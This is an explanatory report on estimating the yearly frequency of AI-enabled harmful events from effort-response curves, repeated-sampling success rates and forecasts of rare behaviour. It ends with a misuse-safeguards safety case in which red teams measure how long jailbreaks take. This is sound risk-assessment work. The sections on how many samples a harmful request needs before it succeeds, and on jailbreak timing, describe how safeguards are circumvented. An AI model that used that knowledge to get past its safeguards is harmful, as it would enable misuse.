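# Converting AI effort-response curves into expected frequencies of harmful events

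## From the success of one attempt to a yearly rate

An effort-response curve gives the probability that an attempt at a task succeeds, as a function of the time, tries or money someone puts into it. In research on the misuse of AI, the task is a harmful one, such as breaking into a company's network, and the curve matters because help from an AI system may raise it. Governments and AI companies, however, mostly want to know how often the harm will happen. To get from the curve to a yearly number of harmful events, we also need to know how many people want to cause the harm, how often they try, and which obstacles remain after the AI system has helped as much as it can.

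Tests of AI systems rarely supply those facts. Suppose a test finds that people succeed at a dangerous task three times as often with a system's help as without it. That result could mean no additional harmful events a year if nobody wants to cause the harm, or hundreds if thousands of people try every month. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make this criticism of the safety frameworks of the large AI companies, which set thresholds for what a model can do and attach precautions to each threshold. They argue that capability is only the source of the risk, and that analyzing it alone often misses who the attackers are, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Most tests also cover narrow skills and establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

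The method for closing this gap is decades older than these AI systems. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as the set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. Their best-known example came from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study contained curves showing how often various kinds of accidents, including air crashes and dam failures, kill more than a given number of people.

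*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Multiplying that limit by the hours flown gives a yearly number: a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have fewer than 0.05 such failures a year. The calculation for attacks works the same way, with attempts in place of flight hours, though the analogy is imperfect because attackers, unlike aircraft parts, adapt to their chances of success. The paper names aviation as a precedent because the industry moved over time from verbal to numerical assessments of risk.

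### The rate equation

The expected number of successful harmful events per year, written λ (lambda), is a product of four factors:

λ = N × k × p × b

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| N | Motivated actors: people or groups that would try to cause the harm in a given year | actors |
| k | Attempts that each of them makes | attempts per actor per year |
| p | Per-attempt success: the probability that one attempt succeeds at the steps the curve covers | none (0 to 1) |
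| b | Bottleneck factor: the probability of passing the remaining steps, given success at the covered ones | none (0 to 1) |
| λ | Event rate | successful events per year |

Multiplying the number of actors (N) by the attempts per actor per year (k) gives attempts per year, and multiplying that by the two probabilities gives successful events per year. Published models factor this product differently. Murray and colleagues use the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of completing every step of the attack, and the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines N and k into one number, the independent attack attempts per year. Murray and colleagues give a good reason to keep N and k separate, which is that AI may affect each by a different route. Better odds of success may tempt more people to attack, which raises N,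 while faster work lets each attacker launch more attacks, which raises k.

The probability p covers the steps for which somebody has measured an effort-response curve, and b covers everything else that has to go right, such as laboratory work or getting hold of materials. The two can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each number is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. This is the chain rule of probability, as Anterola and colleagues point out for their own chain of attack steps. It would therefore be wrong to multiply p by a value of b estimated for the general public, because the people who get through the steps in p are probably more capable than average.

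The word "attempt" must mean the same thing in k as in p. Mismatches are easy to make because the two numbers usually come from different sources. Suppose p = 0.01 comes from an experiment in which each participant worked on the task for a month. An analyst then estimates k from reports on real offenders that count every evening somebody spent on a plan, 40 a year. Multiplying the two gives each evening the success probability of a whole month. If a real offender puts in the equivalent of two months a year, k should be 2, so the mismatch inflates λ twentyfold. Conversely, combining p from a one-hour test with a k that counts only long projects makes λ too small. The analyst can't correct the first error by simply dividing p by the number of evenings in a month, because one actor's retries share that actor's weaknesses and success may not grow in proportion to effort.

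The event also needs a definition. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which deals with attacks on a single organisation's software, proposes a materiality threshold to separate attacks the organisation would record as losses from attacks in general. Even with the same attackers, λ for "any intrusion" and λ for "an intrusion that costs over $1 million" can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Why the count follows a Poisson distribution

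λ is an average, and no year contains 0.2 of an attack. To say how likely a year with at least one event is, one needs a probability distribution for the yearly count. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many independent opportunities and each has a small chance of producing one.

It follows from a short calculation. Let there be n attempts in a year, each with the same small probability q = p × b of full success. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − q, and the chance that all n fail is (1 − q)^n. Since λ = n × q, this equals (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows while λ stays put (e is the constant 2.718...). So

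annual probability of at least one event = 1 − e^(−λ)

The same argument gives the probability of exactly m events in a year as λ^m × e^(−λ) / m!. The approximation is very good for the values that matter here. With 100 attempts, each with a 1 in 500 chance of success, the exact probability that all of them fail is 81.86%, and the approximation, e^(−0.2), is 81.87%.

The number of attempts need not be known in advance to be exactly 100. If attempts arrive at random, as a Poisson process with an average of μ per year, and each succeeds with the same probability q, independently of the others, then the successes also form a Poisson process, with rate μ × q. The case of no successes can be checked directly. The probability of exactly *a* attempts is μ^a × e^(−μ) / a!, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^a. Multiplying the two and summing over every possible *a* gives e^(−μ) × e^(μ(1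 − q)), which simplifies to e^(−μq), the probability of no events in a Poisson process with rate μq. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the same step for incidents in which an AI agent disrupts software that many firms share. Only a fraction of incidents spread that widely, and those that do form a Poisson process at the reduced rate.

Under this model, the probability that t years pass without an event is e^(−λt), and the average wait until the next event is 1/λ years.

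All this rests on assumptions that real attackers can violate:

- **Independence.** One attempt's outcome must not change the odds of another. Imitation breaks this, and so does a shared cause, such as a flaw in an AI system's safeguards that every attacker discovers in the same week. Events then cluster, and the yearly count varies more than a Poisson model allows.
- **Constant rate.** For the annual probability this assumption is milder than it looks, since a rate that drifts in a known way can be replaced by its average over the year. The waiting time is more fragile. "One event in five years" describes what would happen if today's rate lasted, and AI companies replace their models within months.
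- **Attempts that do not depend on p.** The calculation changes p and holds N and k where they were. Murray and colleagues make this simplification in their own model and say what is wrong with it: one could expect more actors to try as the probability of success goes up.

### An invented example

Suppose 50 motivated actors each make two attempts a year, with p = 0.01 and b = 0.2. All four numbers are hypothetical.

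λ = 50 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 events per year

The annual probability is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The average wait is five years, but waits vary widely. Half are shorter than three and a half years, and 37% are longer than five.

If an AI system triples p to 0.03 and nothing else changes, λ rises to 0.6. The uplift is then 0.4 events per year, or one extra event every two and a half years. The capability test could not have produced this estimate. With one motivated actor instead of 50, the same tripling would add 0.008 events per year, or one every 125 years.

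When λ triples, the annual probability rises only two and a half times, from 18% to 45%, because it is the chance of at least one event in a year. As events become more frequent, more of them fall in years that already had one, and these add to the rate but not to the probability. The chance of two or more events in a year rises about sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12%. The gap between the increases in rate and annual probability depends on where λ starts, as the table shows for a tripling at three different levels.

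| λ before → after | Annual probability | Chance of two or more events | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 → 0.06 | 2.0% → 5.8% | 0.02% → 0.17% | 50 years → 17 years |
| 0.2 → 0.6 | 18% → 45% | 1.8% → 12% | 5 years → 20 months |
| 2 → 6 | 86% → 99.8% | 59% → 98% | 6 months → 2 months |

The rate and the annual probability are nearly interchangeable for rare events, since tripling the rate nearly triples the probability. But the annual probability is almost useless for measuring uplift when events are common. In the bottom row, it barely changes even though four more attacks happen every year. Comparisons of the world with and without an AI system should therefore use the rate.

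The value of b may also not stay at 0.2 when p triples. Suppose the additional successes come from novices who completed the steps covered by the curve with the AI system's help, but who are worse than the earlier attackers at everything that comes afterwards. If b is 0.05 for them, λ rises to 100 × (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.05) = 0.3, and three quarters of the apparent uplift disappears. Holding the other factors fixed can also make the estimate too low. If the better odds attract 25 more actors and b stays at 0.2, λ is 0.9. The equation holds in all of these cases, but it would be a mistake to change one factor and assume that the others stay the same.

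### Chance variation and ignorance

Nobody can say how many events next year will bring, because events occur at random and because, in practice, nobody knows λ. Even someone who knew that λ was exactly 0.2 could not say whether next year would be one of the 18% with an event. Kaplan and Garrick use different words for these two kinds of uncertainty. "Frequency" is what an experiment with many repetitions, real or imaginary, would measure, and "probability" is a degree of belief. An analyst who is unsure of a rate should then state a probability distribution over possible frequencies. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this the most general and by far the most useful way to express likelihood. The distinction responded to a review committee's main criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, which concerned the uncertainty of its curves.

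Uncertainty about the yearly rate λ hardly changes the probability of an event in a single year, but it matters a lot over several years. For example, one analyst may be certain that λ is 0.2, while another thinks 0.02 and 0.38 are equally likely, which also averages 0.2. They give nearly the same probability of an event next year, 18% and 17%. But the first gives a 14% probability of a decade with no event, and the second gives 42%, because a rate that is low this year is probably low next year too, whereas chance variation doesn't carry over from year to year. After an uneventful decade, the second analyst's belief in the lower rate would rise from 50% to 97%. More data reduce uncertainty about λ in this way, but chance variation would remain even if λ were known exactly.

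Uncertainty about λ is usually large because the errors in its four factors multiply. If each factor has a 90% credible interval that extends a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent on a logarithmic scale, the interval for the product extends a factor of nine in either direction. In the example, where λ = 0.2, the interval for λ runs from 0.02 to 1.8, and the annual probability ranges from 2% to 83%.

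Readers of published estimates should check whether an interval covers only uncertainty about the long-run average or also chance variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range on each factor, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from these ranges and computes the total. They say that all the randomness in the simulation comes from uncertainty about the factors. Their 90% interval for annual damage is therefore a range for the long-run average, and the damage in an actual year can easily fall outside it even if the interval is right. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* points out that an organisation that tracks its incidents can check the predicted probability directly against its own counts. This check is very weak for events that happen once in decades.

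### From a rate to expected harm

Multiplying the rate by the average harm per event, h, gives expected annual harm. The units are consistent, since events per year times dollars per event is dollars per year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes risk as an expected value in this sense. If each event in the example costs $50 million, expected harm is $10 million a year before the AI system and $30 million after it. Anterola and colleagues define the harm due to AI as expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it, summed over every type of attack.

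Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, one $1.2 billion attack a year and 12,000 attacks of $100,000 each have the same expected annual harm. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, treats them differently because its definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident but does not add up smaller incidents over a year. An estimate should therefore report λ and h separately, even if it also reports their product.

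A change that affects λ may also affect h. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), which applies Kaplan and Garrick's scheme to biological attacks, gives the example of an attacker who chooses a more dangerous pathogen. The pathogen may be harder to acquire, which lowers the chance of success. It causes more severe disease, but severe or unusual disease may also provoke a stronger public-health response that limits the damage. The paper concludes that the data needed to quantify such comparisons are not available. Two and a half years later, Anterola and colleagues filled in their formula for cyberattacks with values they describe as illustrative, but still found too little evidence on biological attacks to support a numerical threshold.

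## Repeated tries: how success grows with the number of samples

Of the four factors in the rate equation, p is the easiest to measure, and the method that takes the fewest resources is to have a language model try the same task many times. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a wrong answer on one try and a right one on the next. Researchers can collect 10,000 answers to a problem, count the right ones and plot the chance of at least one success against the number of tries. The plot is an effort-response curve in which effort is the number of samples. Computer scientists call this chance "pass@k", where k is the number of tries. This report uses n instead, because k already stands for the attempts an actor makes per year.

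Most of these data come from mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check every answer. Failures of a model's safeguards can follow similar curves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that some requests produce a harmful answer only after thousands of samples.

### Exponential on each problem, a power law on average

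Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each further try multiplies the chance that every try fails by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 tries, 12% after 20 and 0.003% after 100.

The failure rate averaged over a whole set of problems declines much more slowly. In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of tries n, in proportion to n^(−α) for some constant α. When success is close to 100%, this quantity is almost equal to the failure rate. Under a power law, each cut in failure by a given factor requires multiplying the number of tries by a fixed factor, such as two, whereas under an exponential it requires only a fixed number of extra tries.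 In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues asked how the average can follow a power law when failure on each problem falls exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues trace the power law to the hardest problems. If p is the model's single-try success rate on a problem, then after n tries it has almost certainly solved the problems with p far above 1/n and failed those with p far below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/n. How fast that share shrinks as n grows depends on how many problems have a p very close to zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the share below 1/n is proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. More exactly, a density of C × p^(α−1) near zero gives a negative log success rate that approaches C × Γ(α) × n^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function,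 an extension of the factorial. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the density must have this shape near zero if the average follows a power law.

They checked the argument against two sets of recorded tries: answers by Pythia, a family of small models, to 128 competition mathematics problems, and responses by several better-known models to 159 harmful requests. On each problem and each request, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially as the number of tries grew. The averages across problems and across requests followed power laws, except for Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. This model complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, so the set contained no group of requests that were very hard for it and would have slowed the fall in its average. I think this exception is good evidence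 for the explanation, since the theory predicts a power law only where very hard cases exist.

The power law also breaks down on any finite set of problems once n is large enough for the hardest solvable problem to dominate. The average failure rate then falls exponentially too. If some problems are impossible for the model, failure never falls below their share. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws still turn up so often because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. Neither reason applies to the targets of real attackers, so an exponent from mathematics problems should not go into a model of network intrusions, although the way failure falls with n will still depend on the hardest cases.

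The exponent also varies between models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a steeper power law for models trained with more computing power. The ratio of a weaker model's remaining failures to a stronger model's therefore grows with the number of tries, and comparing them at a single try would not show this.

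### What the spread of difficulty does to success

Suppose a single try succeeds 1% of the time on average across a set of targets, and an actor makes 100 tries at one of them. If all the targets are identical, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

The chance of success on a single try may instead vary across targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(0.1, 9.9) has the same mean, 0.1 / (0.1 + 9.9) = 1%, but about 82% of targets fall below it, and the median target's chance is roughly 1 in 16,000. A few easy targets pull the average up to 1%. The average chance that n tries all fail is B(0.1, 9.9 + n) / B(0.1, 9.9), where B is the beta function. For n = 100 this is 78%, so the chance of at least one success is only 22%.

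| Tries at one target | Success, identical targets | Success, Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, failure eventually falls as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many tries.

The average overstates success after many tries because the easy targets fall first. Further tries at a target that has already fallen add nothing, but a calculation based on the 1% average still includes that target's high odds on every try. The chance of success within n tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is concave in p, so spreading p around a fixed mean can only lower the average result. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which Singh and Singh (2026) use in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* to bound success at large numbers of tries. With a mean of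 1%, average success after 100 tries must be between 1% and 63%. It is 1% if 1% of targets always fall on the first try and the rest never do.

All of this assumes that the actor keeps returning to the same target. Someone who instead tries once at each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance of at least one success, however much the targets vary, because each try has an independent 1% chance. A criminal who moves on after each failure is close to this case, while someone determined to break into one particular organisation keeps returning to the same target. An analyst who has only the 1% average needs to find out which case describes the actors before calculating their chance of success.

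### Counting retries once

Suppose 50 motivated actors each spend 100 tries a year on one target, that success varies as Beta(0.1, 9.9), and that the bottleneck factor b is 0.02. Each actor runs one campaign, meaning a series of tries at a single goal, and the curve puts the campaign's success at 0.22. So

λ = 50 × 1 × 0.22 × 0.02 = 0.22 events per year

When the curve covers an actor's retries, k must count campaigns. If an analyst enters k = 100 instead of k = 1 because each actor tries 100 times, the result is 22 events per year, which is a hundred times too many because the 0.22 already includes the retries.

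Using k = 100 with the single-try success probability of 0.01 gives λ = 1, which is still 4.6 times too high. The product 100 × 0.01 is the expected number of successful tries, so an easy target on which 40 of the 100 tries would succeed is counted 40 times instead of once. Even with identical targets, this shortcut gives 1 instead of the correct 0.63. It is accurate only if n × p is small for every target, including the easy ones.

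Campaigns can overlap as well. If an actor who failed this year spends another 100 tries on the same target next year, the analyst should read the curve at 200 tries, where success is 27%. Treating the two years as independent campaigns would give 39%, because it ignores the evidence from the first 100 failures that the target is hard.

A more basic mistake is to confuse tries at getting an answer with attempts at causing harm. A sample from a language model takes seconds, whereas an attempt at harm may take months of work and expose the actor to arrest. An actor who draws 100 samples to get one correct answer and then acts on it has made one attempt. The bottleneck factor applies once, because a second copy of the same correct answer doesn't help someone who lacks the skill or materials to use the first.

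The curve also counts a problem as solved if any of the n answers is right, whether or not the actor knows which. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical analysis of repeated sampling, explicitly assumes a perfect verifier that recognises the successful try. In programming, automatic tests come close to this. But someone with 100 answers and no way of telling them apart has to pick one, and the chance of success is back to 1%. If each answer can be tested only by acting on it, the relevant n is the number of answers the actor can test, which may be two or three.

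Finally, the formula requires the tries to be independent, each with the same probability of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, say that this excludes methods where the model learns from earlier failures, such as repairing code after an error message. Learning makes success rise faster than the formula predicts, and a defender who notices the failed tries makes it rise more slowly. Curves measured in months of work rather than samples avoid part of this problem, because they include the effect of what people learn as they work.

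### Predicting many tries from a few

Companies can test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before release, but the public may send it billions a day. If 1,000 independent tries produce no success, the success rate per try could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 tries have a 26% chance of producing at least one success. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves under realistic conditions, loses resolution once events are rare enough. Better sampling helps to some extent. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the probabilities of rarer events.

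The usual approach is to calculate average success for each number of tries in the test, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Not every dataset follows a power law, and those that do may follow it only when the number of tries is large. If failure is the sum of two power laws, the larger one can dominate a small test while the one that declines more slowly dominates with more tries, so the line will have the wrong slope. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

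Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting the distribution of single-try success rates instead, and calculating the curve from it. This is difficult because many problems have no successes in the test, so nobody knows how hard they are. Their number is known, however, and the fitted distribution must put the right share of problems in the range too low to measure. On artificial data with a known power law, this method reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with the straight line, or equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

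Kazdan and Schaeffer, who worked on both papers, later found that this estimator consistently underestimates success at large n. The replacement fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and uses most of the available tries on problems the model has not yet solved. From 1 to 100 tries per problem, it predicts success after 10 to 1,000 tries, and the team checked these predictions against 10,000 recorded tries per problem. It beat both older methods on mathematics, programming and safeguard tests, in some cases with a mean squared error more than ten times lower. In an artificial test with 64 problems and only 256 tries in total, the beta fit missed success after 1,000 tries by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 17 for the earlier estimator, even without concentrating tries on unsolved problems. However, this test gave the beta fit an advantage, because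 the artificial difficulties followed a uniform distribution, which is itself a beta distribution.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used a mixture of up to four beta distributions and tested this method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark. From 10 tries per task, they predicted success averaged over every number of tries from 1 to 60, with a mean error of 2.9 percentage points. The error was 5.1 points when they treated each task's observed success rate as its true rate. Uncertainty remains large in small tests, with 95% intervals 25 to 30 points wide for 30 tasks and five tries each. The paper recommends counting directly whenever the test already contains as many tries as the prediction needs.

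Singh and Singh proved that a test with a fixed number of tries per problem generally can't determine the success rate for a larger number of tries, even with unlimited problems. In the example with a mean of 1%, a test that makes one try at each target succeeds 1% of the time whether the targets are identical or follow Beta(0.1, 9.9), so testing more targets can't show whether 100 tries would succeed 63% or 22% of the time. A second try at each target would begin to distinguish the two cases, because both tries would succeed more often if some targets were easier than others. In general, n tries per problem determine the means of p, p², and so on up to p^n, but the success rate for more tries also depends on the means of higher powers.

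To see how much this matters in practice, they took problems with 10,000 recorded tries each and asked what a test with unlimited problems, but only 16 tries at each, would show about the failure rate after 1,000 tries. The table gives the range of failure rates that would fit such a test's results, and the corresponding success rates.

| Problems and model | Failure after 1,000 tries | Highest ÷ lowest | Success after 1,000 tries | Highest ÷ lowest |
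|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 0.09% to 17% | 183 | 83% to 99.9% | 1.2 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 92% to 99.997% | 1.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3 70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 99.5% to 99.8% | 1.0 |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama 3 70B | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 22.5% to 49.7% | 2.2 |

Singh and Singh emphasise the ratios for failure, which reach 2,612. An event rate is calculated from success instead, which reverses the order. The largest ambiguity in failure changes λ by less than a tenth, while the smallest, on CodeContests, more than doubles it. Harmful tasks that a model rarely completes resemble CodeContests more than school mathematics. With 64 tries per problem, the CodeContests range narrows almost to a single value, so extra tries per problem help more here than extra problems. Even with 10,000 tries, 87 of the 140 programming problems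 had no success, and their true single-try success rate could be zero or 1 in 100,000.

### From a test to a deployed model

The methods so far predict the results of repeated tries at the same problems. But when a company releases a model, many people send many different requests, most of them once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the results of such use from small tests. For each request, they measured the probability p that the model gives a specified harmful output. Nearly all these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few highest, so they used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They converted each p to −log(−log p), plotted the ten highest values in the test against the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended a straight line. A test with 1,000 requests shows how the probability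 grows between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of requests. The line extends this trend to the top 0.001%, where one request in 100,000 would be expected to fall.

The extreme-value method used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a target output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which is a poor proxy for useful help. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

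For event rates, their most relevant forecast is the chance that at least one request out of many succeeds when each is sent once. This chance is 1 minus the product of the individual chances of failure, and when it is small, it nearly equals the expected number of successes. When they used 1,000 test requests to forecast it for 10,000 to 500,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average. This error carries over to λ in full, and it is larger than the factor of nine that resulted from threefold uncertainty in all four factors in the earlier example.

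Real use would probably be harder to forecast. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated adversaries did not adapt to refusals, though real ones may. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating by six. The number of requests is an input to the forecasts, and for a single actor it depends on how long that person keeps trying.

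## A safety case for safeguards: combining a success curve with how long people try

How long people keep trying matters because the safeguards on AI systems mostly slow attackers down. A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block such requests) and ban the accounts of people who persist. A determined user may still find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past these defences. If finding one takes three weeks, the safeguards stop everyone who would have given up after two and delay everyone else. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) turns this idea into a formula for expected yearly harm. The team came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other institutions.

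The formula is the quantitative part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. A hypothetical company wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less expected harm through one type of attack than some threshold. The actors are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

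### From a success curve to a rate

The model needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Effort distribution: how likely an actor is to stop after time t | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if the company releases no assistant | Expert judgement |
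| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Q | Requests an actor makes per unit of time to the assistant without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests | Tests of the safeguards |

For any success curve p(t), the expected annual harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

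The integral averages the chance of success over every possible stopping time, weighting each by how common it is. For example, if half of all actors stopped after one month, with a 1% chance of success by then, and half stopped after six months, with a 4% chance, the average attempt would succeed 2.5% of the time. In the terms of the rate equation, a is N × k and the integral is the chance of success per attempt. The bottleneck factor b does not appear because the experts estimate the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Leaving out D gives the event rate λ.

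Using the average stopping time instead of the whole distribution can give the wrong answer. Suppose nobody can succeed in less than six months. If actors stop after three months on average, the curve at three months gives a success rate of zero. But some actors keep trying for more than six months (14% of them, if stopping times follow an exponential distribution), and all of the risk comes from them.

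Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant. The published formula for the risk without an assistant contains p_pre(t), the curve with AI. This is apparently a misprint for p_none(t), the curve without AI in the paper's definitions. Taken literally, the formula would make the uplift negative for any safeguard that slows attackers down.

### How safeguards shift the curve

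The company estimates the time E(r) using a red team, people it pays to attack its own safeguards. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the company records how many requests the member has succeeded with as time passes. Graders score the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Repeated bans would interrupt the test, so the company lets testers continue and adds to their recorded time whenever it would have banned them. A separate team estimates how much time each ban should add. The company then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them.

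Clymer and colleagues use this time cost to turn the curve for the unprotected assistant into a curve for the protected one, p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes 60 requests a month to the unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards for those 60 requests takes another half a month, the novice needs 1.5 months to reach the same chance of success. Repeating this calculation for every number of requests r moves each point of the curve to the right by E(r), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

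### An invented example

Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year and that their stopping times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of three months. About 37% of attempts then last longer than three months, and 2% longer than a year. Let the success curve be

p(t) = 0.05 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

which rises towards a ceiling of 5% and gets 63% of the way there after τ months. Let τ be 24 months without AI and 9 months with an unprotected assistant. All of these numbers are hypothetical.

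For an exponential distribution with mean m, the integral is 0.05 × m / (m + τ), which gives each attempt a 0.56% chance of success without AI and 1.25% with it. Multiplying by 20 attempts per year gives 0.11 and 0.25 events per year, so the unprotected assistant adds 0.14 events per year.

Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes a fixed 1.5 months. In that time, 39% of the actors give up. The other 61% carry on for another three months on average, because under an exponential distribution, how much longer people try doesn't depend on how long they have already tried. They therefore succeed as often as users of the unprotected assistant, and the rate is 0.61 × 0.25, or 0.15 events per year.

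The benefit depends on how long actors persist. If attempts averaged one month, the same safeguards would cut the rate by 78%, from 0.10 to 0.02. If attempts averaged a year, the cut would be only 12%, from 0.57 to 0.50. A company that knows its safeguards delay attackers by 1.5 months therefore also needs an estimate of f(t) to calculate how much the rate falls, and no test of an AI system measures f(t).

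The shifted curve also assumes that every actor spends 1.5 months on the safeguards, including people who would do better without the assistant. Someone who stops after a month would have no chance of success with it, compared with 0.2% without it. The two curves cross at 2.4 months. If each actor uses AI only when planning to work for longer than that, the rate is 0.17 events per year instead of 0.15, and the uplift is 0.056 instead of 0.041. In that case, the shifted curve alone understates uplift by more than a quarter. Real actors don't know in advance how long they will last, so 0.17 is the highest rate this choice could produce.

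The error grows as safeguards improve:

| Time cost of safeguards | Rate if everyone uses AI | Uplift | Rate if actors use AI only when it helps | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| 1.5 months | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.056 |
| 3 months | 0.092 | −0.019 | 0.134 | 0.023 |
| 6 months | 0.034 | −0.077 | 0.115 | 0.004 |

At three months, the shifted curve implies that releasing the assistant prevents attacks, because would-be attackers waste time on its safeguards. Some might, but a company shouldn't take credit for that in a safety case. Using the higher of p_post(t) and p_none(t) at each t fixes this.

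Two safeguards that cause the same total delay can also have different effects. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, takes time to find only once, whereas weaker methods may take extra time on every request. If the safeguards add half a day to each day of work, an actor who completes three months of work again loses 1.5 months. But the rate is 0.18 instead of 0.15, because actors who stop early lose less time.

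Averages can mislead here as well, since E(r) varies between people. Suppose half the actors find a jailbreak immediately and the other half need three months. The mean is still 1.5 months, but the rate is 0.17 instead of 0.15, because the safeguards don't delay half of the actors at all. A company that enters its red team's average time into the model would miss this difference, so it should calculate the rate for each tester's curve and then average the rates.

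### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false, but say that a company can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Without such adjustments, most of the assumptions understate the risk.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Likely error in the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | AI makes faster success possible | Too low |
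| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they arrive evenly | Better odds attract more actors, or safeguards deter some | Too low, or too high if deterrence dominates |
| Attempts are independent | Actors share jailbreaks or imitate each other | Average correct if the inputs are, but yearly variation too low |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI increases the damage or keeps people trying for longer | Too low |
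| Actors make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They avoid the best-protected topics or use something else | Too low |
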